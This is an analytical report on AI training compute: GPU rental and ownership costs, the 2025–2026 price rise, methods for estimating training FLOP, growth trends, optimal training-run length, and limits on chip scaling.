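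The return on capital depends on who owns the chips. According to SemiAnalysis, the large "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs, pay more for capital than the hyperscalers do, and newer neoclouds pay more still. Doubling the price of electricity affects the ownership calculation less than the other changes do, except for lengthening the chip's life from five years to six.

These differences also affect estimates for a single run. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would cost $71 million at the rental figure and $43 million at the ownership figure. Patel and Nishball calculate $29 million for its main training phase by combining the ownership price with 54 per cent utilisation. None of the three is wrong, but a forecaster who takes a budget from one method and FLOP per dollar from another could easily be off by a factor of two.

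Patel and Nishball found that the newer GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much to own per hour as an H100. It has about 2.5 times the 16-bit speed, so at equal utilisation it performs about 1.6 times as many operations per dollar. But as of August 2025, nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 systems, because the software was immature and the connections between chips often failed.

### What training runs have cost

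The most detailed study of past costs is by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They looked at models that were among the ten with the most training compute when they came out. Instead of assuming a fixed working life, they charged each run for the value its chips lost while it lasted:

**hardware cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32**

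The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value if price-performance improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, as it had for 32-bit arithmetic, so a chip keeps about 72 per cent of its value after one year. Under this method, an H100 that cost $31,250, including its share of the equipment, costs $1.15 an hour when new, $0.83 after one year and $0.60 after two, so the same training run on the same machines is cheaper if the developer waits.

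The estimated electricity cost is the product of the chip-hours, the server's rated power, the share of that power it actually draws (75 per cent for GPUs), a factor for cooling and power distribution, and the price of energy.

By this method GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. The hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the run, because the run used up only a small part of the chips' value. A "billion-dollar training run" can therefore mean a billion dollars' worth of chip time or a run on a billion dollars' worth of chips, and the first would involve far more compute.

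Cottier and colleagues found that chips made up 44 per cent of the cost of hardware and energy on average. The rest of the server took 29 per cent, the network between servers 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent. They left out buildings, maintenance, data centre staff and interest on loans. These omissions are substantial, since the building and the operating staff alone make up about a quarter of the total in the H100 calculation above. When they used cloud rental prices instead, their estimates were about twice as high on average.

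Only a few training costs were known well enough to check the study's two methods. Meta's logbook for its model OPT-175B implies a cost of about $2 million, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the ownership method gave $0.7 million. The study's ownership estimates for models trained on GPUs are judged accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

The final training run is also only part of a model's cost, because developers use computing power for experiments, failed attempts, smaller versions and testing. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, about 45 cents of each dollar spent on computing goes into the final run. Pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total development cost of the four models studied.

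That share has probably fallen since. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) write that many companies developing large models now spend about ten times as much on GPUs as on employees. This ratio covers company-wide spending, including GPUs that serve customers, so it does not give the staff share of any one model's cost. But a forecaster who still deducts a third or more of a frontier budget for researchers is probably deducting too much.

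The growth rate is more certain than any single cost estimate. Cottier and colleagues found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and the rental method gave almost the same rate. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips raised the rate to about threefold. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated growth of 3.2-fold a year for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. At Epoch AI's current rate of 3.5-fold a year, the cost doubles every 6.6 months.

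The assumed growth rate matters even over a few years. If the cost of a training run starts at GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and grows 2.4-fold a year, it reaches about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, in line with Cottier and colleagues' projection. If it grows 3.5-fold a year, it reaches $4.7 billion.

### Prices since October 2025

The cost of a given amount of computing power mostly fell until late 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38 per cent. Most observers had expected the H100 to become much cheaper as Blackwell chips arrived.

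SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 suppliers and customers each month and reports the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The two headline prices are midpoints of that range. The table below shows one-year contracts from a longer series, published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The last column again assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 35 per cent utilisation.

| Period | Range, dollars per hour | Midpoint | FLOP per dollar |
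|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | $1.95 | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |

From early 2023 to October 2025, the contract price fell at a rate that would halve it about every three years, near the slow end of the range commonly assumed. By March 2026, it had risen back to its March 2024 level.

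SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals itself, so it has a commercial interest in this market. Other sources also report that rental prices have risen, but they don't always agree on how much. Sources in China put the rise since October 2025 at 20 to 30 per cent, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*.

Rental price series measure different things, and joining two of them can create a false trend or hide a real one. On-demand customers rent by the hour without a commitment, and suppliers usually keep that price fixed until their machines are nearly full or nearly empty. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which combines several kinds of offer, fell only from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while the one-year contract price rose by 38 per cent. Comparing the October contract price with the March composite price would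 give a rise of 65 per cent. In mid-October 2026, an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Later evidence has to come from changes within other series. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which rents had risen since January 2026 by 35 per cent for the H100, 160 per cent for the newer H200 and 120 per cent for the B200, a Blackwell chip. The data came from Ornn, a start-up in which the firm's crypto fund has invested. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that another index, for Nvidia's B300, rose from $4.55 to $7.72 an hour in the year to the end of October 2026.

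Purchase prices are rising too. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that server makers had told some of Nvidia's biggest customers to expect price increases, in many cases above 15 per cent, on systems shipping from early 2027. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), which carried the report, attributes the increases to the soaring cost of memory chips. Smaller buyers may face larger increases. In November, Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("A large rise in AI server prices") reported that sellers such as Dell and Lenovo were asking for 25 to 30 per cent more than the price agreed months earlier, and in some cases 45 per cent more.

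A B300 system sells for about $600,000 outside China, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Tom's Hardware). If that price is for a standard eight-chip server, it is 3.2 times the 2025 price of the H100 server, for about 2.5 times the 16-bit speed. A buyer who trains with 16-bit numbers would then get about a fifth less speed per dollar than in 2025. This comparison is uncertain because Tom's Hardware calls the system a "rack", which may not mean an eight-chip server, and because the B300 does much better with shorter numbers.

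### How much progress a price rise cancels

If FLOP per dollar doubles every T years, a price rise of p sets it back by

**years lost = T × log₂(1 + p)**

For a 15 per cent rise and a doubling time of 2.5 years, this is 2.5 × 0.20, or half a year.

| Price rise | Years lost, doubling every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
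| 38% (one-year H100 contracts) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 45% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The formula applies to whichever price rose. A 15 per cent increase in the price of a server raises the full cost of owning an H100 by only about 8 per cent, because the costs of the network, building and electricity do not rise with it. This 8 per cent rise cancels a little over three months of progress.

A forecast to 2041 depends more on whether prices keep rising than on the size of a single rise. A single permanent price increase of 15 per cent would leave FLOP per dollar 13 per cent lower in 2041, and one of 38 per cent would leave it 28 per cent lower. Both effects are small compared with the 5.7-fold difference in FLOP per dollar between doubling times of two and three years. If prices for the same performance instead rose by an extra 15 per cent every year, a doubling time of 2.5 years would lengthen to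 five, and the gain over 15 years would fall from 64-fold to about 8-fold.

### Shortage or change of trend

The present rise looks more like the result of a shortage. Demand grew suddenly as people began to use AI agents, which carry out long tasks and use far more computing power than a chat does. SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices rose about sixfold in a year, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, estimates that high-bandwidth memory makes up 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of building an AI accelerator. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data centre operators postponed or cancelled projects, which tightened supply further.

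The market has recovered from a similar shortage before, in 2023 and 2024. Server makers also widened their margins then, but the price of one-year H100 contracts had fallen by more than 40 per cent by October 2025. Prices still respond to supply. When new US export rules left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese companies, the B300 index fell by 7 per cent within weeks.

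Some evidence suggests that high prices could last for several years. In October 2026, a Chinese supplier asked 84,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a five-year lease, compared with 87,000 for a one-year lease elsewhere in the country, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. If both sides expected rents to halve every 2.5 years, the five-year lease should have been nearly 40 per cent cheaper, but it was only about 3 per cent cheaper. This is one unsigned quote from a market where export controls keep chips scarce, but American customers have also renewed H100 contracts at the rates they agreed two or three years earlier.

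A futures market would give better evidence of what traders expect, but Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that the exchange operator CME has postponed its planned contracts on GPU rental prices. Two investors told Newcomer they had turned down deals in this field because they doubted the shortage would last.

The price rise is most plausibly a one-time increase that will partly reverse, with the timing depending on how long memory stays scarce. There is no evidence since 2023 that prices for the same performance will climb every year until 2041. A forecaster can therefore keep the long-run doubling time but start from a lower level, about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for a developer who rents and up to 9 × 10¹⁷ for one who bought H100s before the increases.

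Lower supplier margins could eventually raise that level. Nvidia's gross margin is 75 per cent, so a chip costs a quarter of its price to produce. If competition cut the margin to 50 per cent, the price would halve. In Cottier and colleagues' figures, chips make up 44 per cent of the cost of hardware and energy, so the total would fall by 22 per cent and a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as many operations. This one-time gain would equal almost a year of progress at a 2.5-year doubling time.

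Google already avoids most of Nvidia's margin by using its own TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that each chip costs Google about $5,000, which they give as one reason Gemini Ultra was cheaper to train than GPT-4 despite using more compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are developing their own chips too. All of these companies need memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, so while memory is scarce, part of what they save may go to the memory makers.

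## Measuring how fast training compute has grown, and why

Developers of the largest models rarely publish how much compute they used, so outsiders estimate it. The largest collection of estimates is Epoch AI's *AI models*, a database of more than 3,500 models going back to 1950. Researchers fit growth rates to these estimates, so errors in the estimates can carry over into a forecast.

### Estimating a run from outside

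If a developer has described the model and its training data, the usual method is to count the operations with the rule that gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database, gives it in a general form:

**training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data**

For a language model, a training example is one token. To make its prediction (the forward pass), the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so only the parameters that token uses are counted.

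The original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, shows how accurate the rule is. It had 213 million parameters and trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from 62 million parameters in lookup tables that turn words into lists of numbers, a step that requires no arithmetic. Without those parameters, the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

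If the model or the data are secret, researchers use the hardware identity (chips, peak speed, utilisation and duration). For its image model iGPT-L, OpenAI disclosed only that training took about 2,500 days of V100 time. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, at which a V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and 30 per cent utilisation:

**2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP**

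Utilisation for large runs is typically 30 to 50 per cent, so guessing it wrong usually causes a modest error. Not knowing the number format can change the estimate by a factor of four. For recent models, the number of chips and the length of the run are often uncertain too. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. At 35 per cent utilisation, 40,000 chips running for 90 days would perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 chips running for 165 days would perform 4.9 × 10²⁶.

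When even the hardware is unknown, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. They fit a curve of score against training compute for models whose compute they know, then find the compute at which the curve reaches this model's score. This only works if the models are about equally efficient. A developer with better algorithms would get a higher score from the same compute, so the method would overestimate the compute used.

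Epoch AI gives each record a confidence label. It puts a 90 per cent probability on "confident" figures being right within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. The estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips used and how long training took.

These errors matter less for growth rates. If one of two estimates five years apart is wrong by a factor of three, the yearly growth factor between them is off by about 25 per cent. Overestimating utilisation by the same factor for every model would not change the growth rate. Errors that change over time are a bigger problem, and they could arise if developers keep disclosing less.

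### Growth since 1952

The 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues covered 123 important systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. It then doubled every four to nine months as researchers took up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Sevilla and colleagues also identified a separate group of very large models from late 2015 onwards, whose compute doubled about every ten months. They chose this group partly by judgement and had few data points, so its slower growth may be noise.

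Earlier studies had reached very different results. Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, using 15 systems. Lyzhov added seven later models and found that growth had slowed to a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020. Much of this disagreement came from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind trained in 2017. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

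The estimate for AlphaGo Zero has since changed greatly, and Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 500 times less than GPT-3. The new figure may leave out the simulated games that produced the training data, although those games used most of the compute. A forecaster who trusted the trend to 2020 would therefore have relied on one unusual model and on a choice about what to count.

In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as much data. It also simplified the definition of a frontier model to one that ranked among the top ten in training compute when it was released. The table compares the main results with those from 2022.

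| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (2022 study) | 1952 to 2010 | 1.5× | 21 months |
| All but the very large (2022 study) | 2010 to 2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Very large (2022 study) | late 2015 to 2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Notable (2024 study) | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Frontier, without AlphaGo (2024 study) | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
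| Frontier, with AlphaGo (2024 study) | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Ten largest language models (2024 study) | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018, though the estimated date and size of the slowdown depend on how analysts fit the trend line. One possible explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly on existing machines. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took time to build. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation.

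Growth in the training compute of language models also slowed, but later. Across all notable language models, compute grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, partly because the early ones were small and caught up with the rest of the field around the time of GPT-3 in 2020. Extending the 9.5-fold rate for five years would give about 25 times as much compute as extending the later rate of fivefold a year.

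GPT-4's estimated training compute supports a growth rate of four to five times a year. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, training compute would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023 if it grew four times a year, and 3 × 10²⁵ if it grew five times a year. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between these figures. But someone in 2020 would not have known which rate to use. Data from before GPT-3 gave a rate of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models, so predictions for GPT-4 would have ranged from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

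Epoch AI's dashboard still shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. This estimate is based on the five largest models at each date.

### The largest known runs

The largest published estimate for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is about 1,600 times the compute used for GPT-3, released just over five years earlier, so the compute of the largest known training run grew 4.2-fold a year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, it grew 3.9-fold a year. Growth rates measured between single models are rough, but these suggest that the dashboard's fivefold annual rate may be slightly high for the largest run.

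Outsiders know much less about the models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models, whose developers keep their details private, have been limited since early 2025. If the record for training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, but no published estimate confirms a run of that size.

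The best clues concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month. OpenAI called it its largest training run ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Grace Blackwell chips, which perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 35 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about 1.5 times the estimate for Grok 4.

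OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted or which number format it used. A nine-month run with 8-bit numbers could have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and kept up with the trend, while a run of three or four months with 16-bit numbers would have fallen well short. Other developers may also have trained larger models. The public evidence is therefore not enough to determine whether growth slowed after mid-2025, and a projection that starts from a 2026 model is uncertain by at least a factor of five, even before adding any assumptions about the future.

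### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

To explain the growth, Epoch AI split the training compute of frontier models since 2018 into the factors that multiply to give it. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Utilisation may have grown about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had usable figures.

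Because these factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is proportional to the logarithm of its growth rate. More chips (1.69-fold a year, logarithm 0.52) account for about 41 per cent of the growth, longer runs (1.53-fold, 0.43) for 33 per cent and faster chips (1.41-fold, 0.34) for 27 per cent. The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth measured directly, because many models lack data on one or more factors. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

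Faster chips also cost more, so computing power per dollar grows more slowly than these chip speeds suggest. The next table shows how much of a fivefold yearly growth in training compute would come from computing power per dollar if it grew at the commonly assumed rate.

| Doubling time of computing power per dollar | Gain in five years | Share of growth explained | Gain left for other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
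| 2 years | 5.7× | 22% | 550× |
| 2.5 years | 4× | 17% | 780× |
| 3 years | 3.2× | 14% | 980× |

At this rate, training compute grows 3,125-fold in five years. Even with the fastest doubling time in the table, a developer with a constant budget would get less than a five-hundredth of that growth. The rest comes almost entirely from buying more chip-hours, either by using more chips at once or by running them for longer. A longer run costs more even if the developer buys no extra chips, because the chips it uses can't do other work in the meantime.

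The breakdown also gives reason to doubt that the fivefold rate can continue. About a third of past growth came from longer training runs, and run length is approaching a limit.

### Why very long runs do not pay

A developer who starts a long training run commits to the chips and algorithms available when it starts. Competitors who start later can use better ones, and may finish on the same date with a better model. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) turns this argument into a simple mathematical model.

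Suppose the developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. Technology improves at a continuous rate g, which is the logarithm of its yearly growth factor. A run that starts L years before the deadline uses technology that is L years old by the end, so what it achieves is proportional to

**L × e^(−gL)**

The first term rises with the length of the run, and the second falls as the technology gets older. The slope of this expression is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero when

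**L = 1 / g**

With slower progress, the best run is longer. The table shows the results for several kinds of progress.

| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (2022 estimates) | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms (2022 estimates) | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets (2022 estimates) | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and algorithms (later estimates) | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

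The last row comes from a newer analysis by Epoch AI, which assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The analysis leaves out rising budgets because a developer can add new chips mid-run, so it gains nothing by waiting for a bigger budget. A May 2026 update to the original report added a case that includes growing budgets, better algorithms and new chips during the run. That case gives 10.2 months, close to the newer estimate.

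The model assumes that developers can't change their algorithms once a run has started, but they may be able to adopt some improvements along the way. It also applies less well to small runs on rented chips, because a company that needs only a small part of a cloud provider's capacity can wait until just before the deadline and then rent many chips for a short time. Developers can't do this for the largest runs, which take up too much of the supply.

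The limit is also soft, because in the formula a run of half the best length (4.3 months if the optimum is 8.6) still achieves 82 per cent of the maximum, and one of twice the best length achieves 74 per cent. Concerns that the model leaves out, such as hardware failures or a competitor's release, could easily outweigh the loss from stopping early. Runs may therefore stop getting longer well before nine months, and an occasional longer run would not refute the argument.

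The training time of frontier language models has grown by about 40 per cent a year since 2020, slightly slower than for all frontier models since 2018. In a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an Epoch AI researcher wrote that recent large runs often took up to 90 days and that run lengths across notable models had grown by about 30 per cent a year. At 40 per cent a year, frontier runs would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

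If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth will fall to about 3.6-fold a year once runs stop getting longer, and the doubling time will rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number or speed of their chips fivefold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

Over the 14 years from May 2027 to 2041, growth of 1.4 times a year would multiply the length of a training run by about 110, turning an 8.6-month run into one of about 80 years. A forecaster who extends the whole fivefold trend to 2041 must therefore assume either runs of that length or a further 110-fold increase in hardware to make up for shorter runs.

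The limit on the length of training runs could change by then. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year while hardware kept improving at its present rate, the best length would be about 17 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, it would be less than six months. Either change would have a one-time effect on training compute, of a factor of two or less.

### What counts as training

Until recently, almost all training compute went into pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Developers then post-trained the model to make it more useful. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

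That changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to make reinforcement learning much more effective. In this kind of post-training, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Epoch AI estimated that the new methods could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. For example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training might match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training.

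This is probably why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released a little over five months earlier. The best models of this period were often not the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of them used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. A forecast of the largest run's compute is therefore not a direct forecast of the best model's compute.

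The lull in the best models' training compute may have been temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from a 1 per cent share to match pre-training in eight months, and further growth would then require larger total budgets. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run fits that prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

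Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to estimate. The model spends much of the training time generating attempts, which uses a chip's arithmetic units less fully than pre-training does. If half of a run's chip time goes into pre-training at 35 per cent utilisation and the other half into reinforcement learning at 10 per cent, average utilisation is 22.5 per cent. An outsider who assumes 35 per cent throughout would overestimate the FLOP by more than half.

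It is sometimes unclear what to count as training compute. A developer may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and could either include the large model's compute in the smaller model's total or leave it out. Two companies that did the same work could therefore report very different totals.

### The final run's share of a developer's chips

Developers spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, such as experiments, generating training data and training models they never release. According to Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the final runs of released models made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed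 on the stock exchange.

These shares are far below the 45 per cent implied by the median in Cottier and colleagues' study of training costs. The difference probably arises because that study looked at the development of individual models, while Denain and Wu included all of a company's research. Applying the 45 per cent to OpenAI's whole research budget would overestimate the share that went to final runs by a factor of almost five.

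A training run can use a large share of a company's chips for a few months and still account for a small share of its yearly spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 400,000 at the end of 2024, which suggests about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when it was training GPT-4.5. If the run used 63,000 chips, the middle of the estimated range, it would have occupied nearly a third of the total. Since it lasted about four months, it would have used about a tenth of the chip time available that year.

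Using much more than this would disrupt other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, which it also needed to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You said that tying up around half of its GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible."

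By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI derived this figure from the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power OpenAI had disclosed and the likely mix of chips. OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16 billion in 2025 is consistent with this estimate. At $2 an hour per H100, it would pay for about 900,000 H100s running all year, which is also roughly the average for a stock that grew at a steady percentage rate from 400,000 to 1.7 million over the year.

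If OpenAI had put every one of these chips into a single run for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, it would have obtained

**1.7 million × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds = 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP**

This is about ten times the estimate for Grok 4. The table shows what smaller shares and a longer run would give.

| Share of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 100 days | 8.6 months |
|---|---|---|
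| One tenth | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| One third | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁷ |
| All | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

The first row is probably too low for a major run, and the last is unrealistic. Astra was trained on 100,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. That was 15 per cent of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it had at the time of the run if its stock kept growing. OpenAI could therefore have trained a considerably larger model by diverting GPUs from other work.

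AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use about 20 per cent of its compute for training runs, 35 per cent for experiments and 20 per cent for generating training data. The estimates for OpenAI suggest that a single large run could occupy between 15 and 33 per cent of a leading developer's chips while it lasts.

Developers could keep training compute growing quickly for a while by using a rising share of their computing power for their largest run. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. If that continued and runs stopped getting longer, the share would have to grow by a quarter each year for training compute to grow fivefold a year. Starting from one third, it would reach 100 per cent in about five years. After that, the largest run could grow only as fast as the developer's total computing power.

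## Whether chips will keep improving until the late 2030s

Once the largest run occupies most of a developer's chips, training compute can grow only through higher spending or better chips. Past improvements came from smaller transistors, larger chips, shorter number formats and circuits specialised for matrix arithmetic, and to a lesser extent from faster memory and cheaper manufacturing. The biggest contributors over the past decade mostly have the least room left for further gains.

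### Why smaller transistors help less than before

Until about 2005, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and cut its energy use. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had described the rule in 1974. If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension to 70 per cent and lowers the voltage to match, twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The energy used each time a transistor switches is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or 34 per cent. Even switching 1.4 times as often, each transistor uses about half as much power, so a chip with twice as many gives off no more heat than before.

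This stopped working because some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt cut in the voltage at which a transistor turns on raises the leakage about tenfold, so manufacturers could not keep lowering the supply voltage. At a constant voltage, shrinking a transistor's dimensions to 70 per cent saves only 30 per cent of the energy per switch, and a chip with twice as many transistors gives off 40 per cent more heat at the same clock speed. Designers largely stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors for parallel work, which suits GPUs.

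CMOS chips, the standard kind of digital chip, now run at about 0.7 volts, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The industry's roadmap includes a reduction to 0.6 volts, which would save about 27 per cent of the energy. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but the paper cites practical minimums of 0.2 and 0.5 volts.

Wires have improved even less. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire on a chip has stayed about the same since 2007, and the roadmap projects no reduction for 15 years. The table shows the energy needed to handle one 16-bit number, converted from the figures that Ho and colleagues list.

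| Task | Energy in picojoules | Equivalent number of 16-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Moving a 16-bit number across the chip | 10 | 64 |
| Reading it from main memory | 80 | about 530 |
| Sending it to another chip | 16 to 160 | about 110 to 1,100 |

An H100 at full speed uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, and arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of that. It is this efficient only because training reuses each number many times after fetching it.

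Smaller transistors may not be cheaper either. Kressel, in a text published by the OECD, explains that printing the finest patterns takes special ultraviolet light sources and repeated exposures, which are so expensive that the production cost per transistor starts to rise.

### What the roadmaps promise

Names such as "3 nanometres" label a generation of manufacturing and do not correspond to any one dimension. The spacing between transistor gates in that generation is about 48 nanometres. The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the industry's joint forecast, projected that it would fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If all other dimensions shrank in proportion, 1.6 times as many transistors would fit in the same area.

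The roadmap has also pushed back its targets. It once projected a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring wires) of 8 nanometres in 2028, but now projects this for 2033 and 7 nanometres for 2034, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, an essayist's review of his own 2021 predictions. The IRDS attributes the delay partly to other ways of saving space, such as moving the power supply to the back of the chip. The essayist could not tell whether scaling had plateaued or engineers kept finding easier gains.

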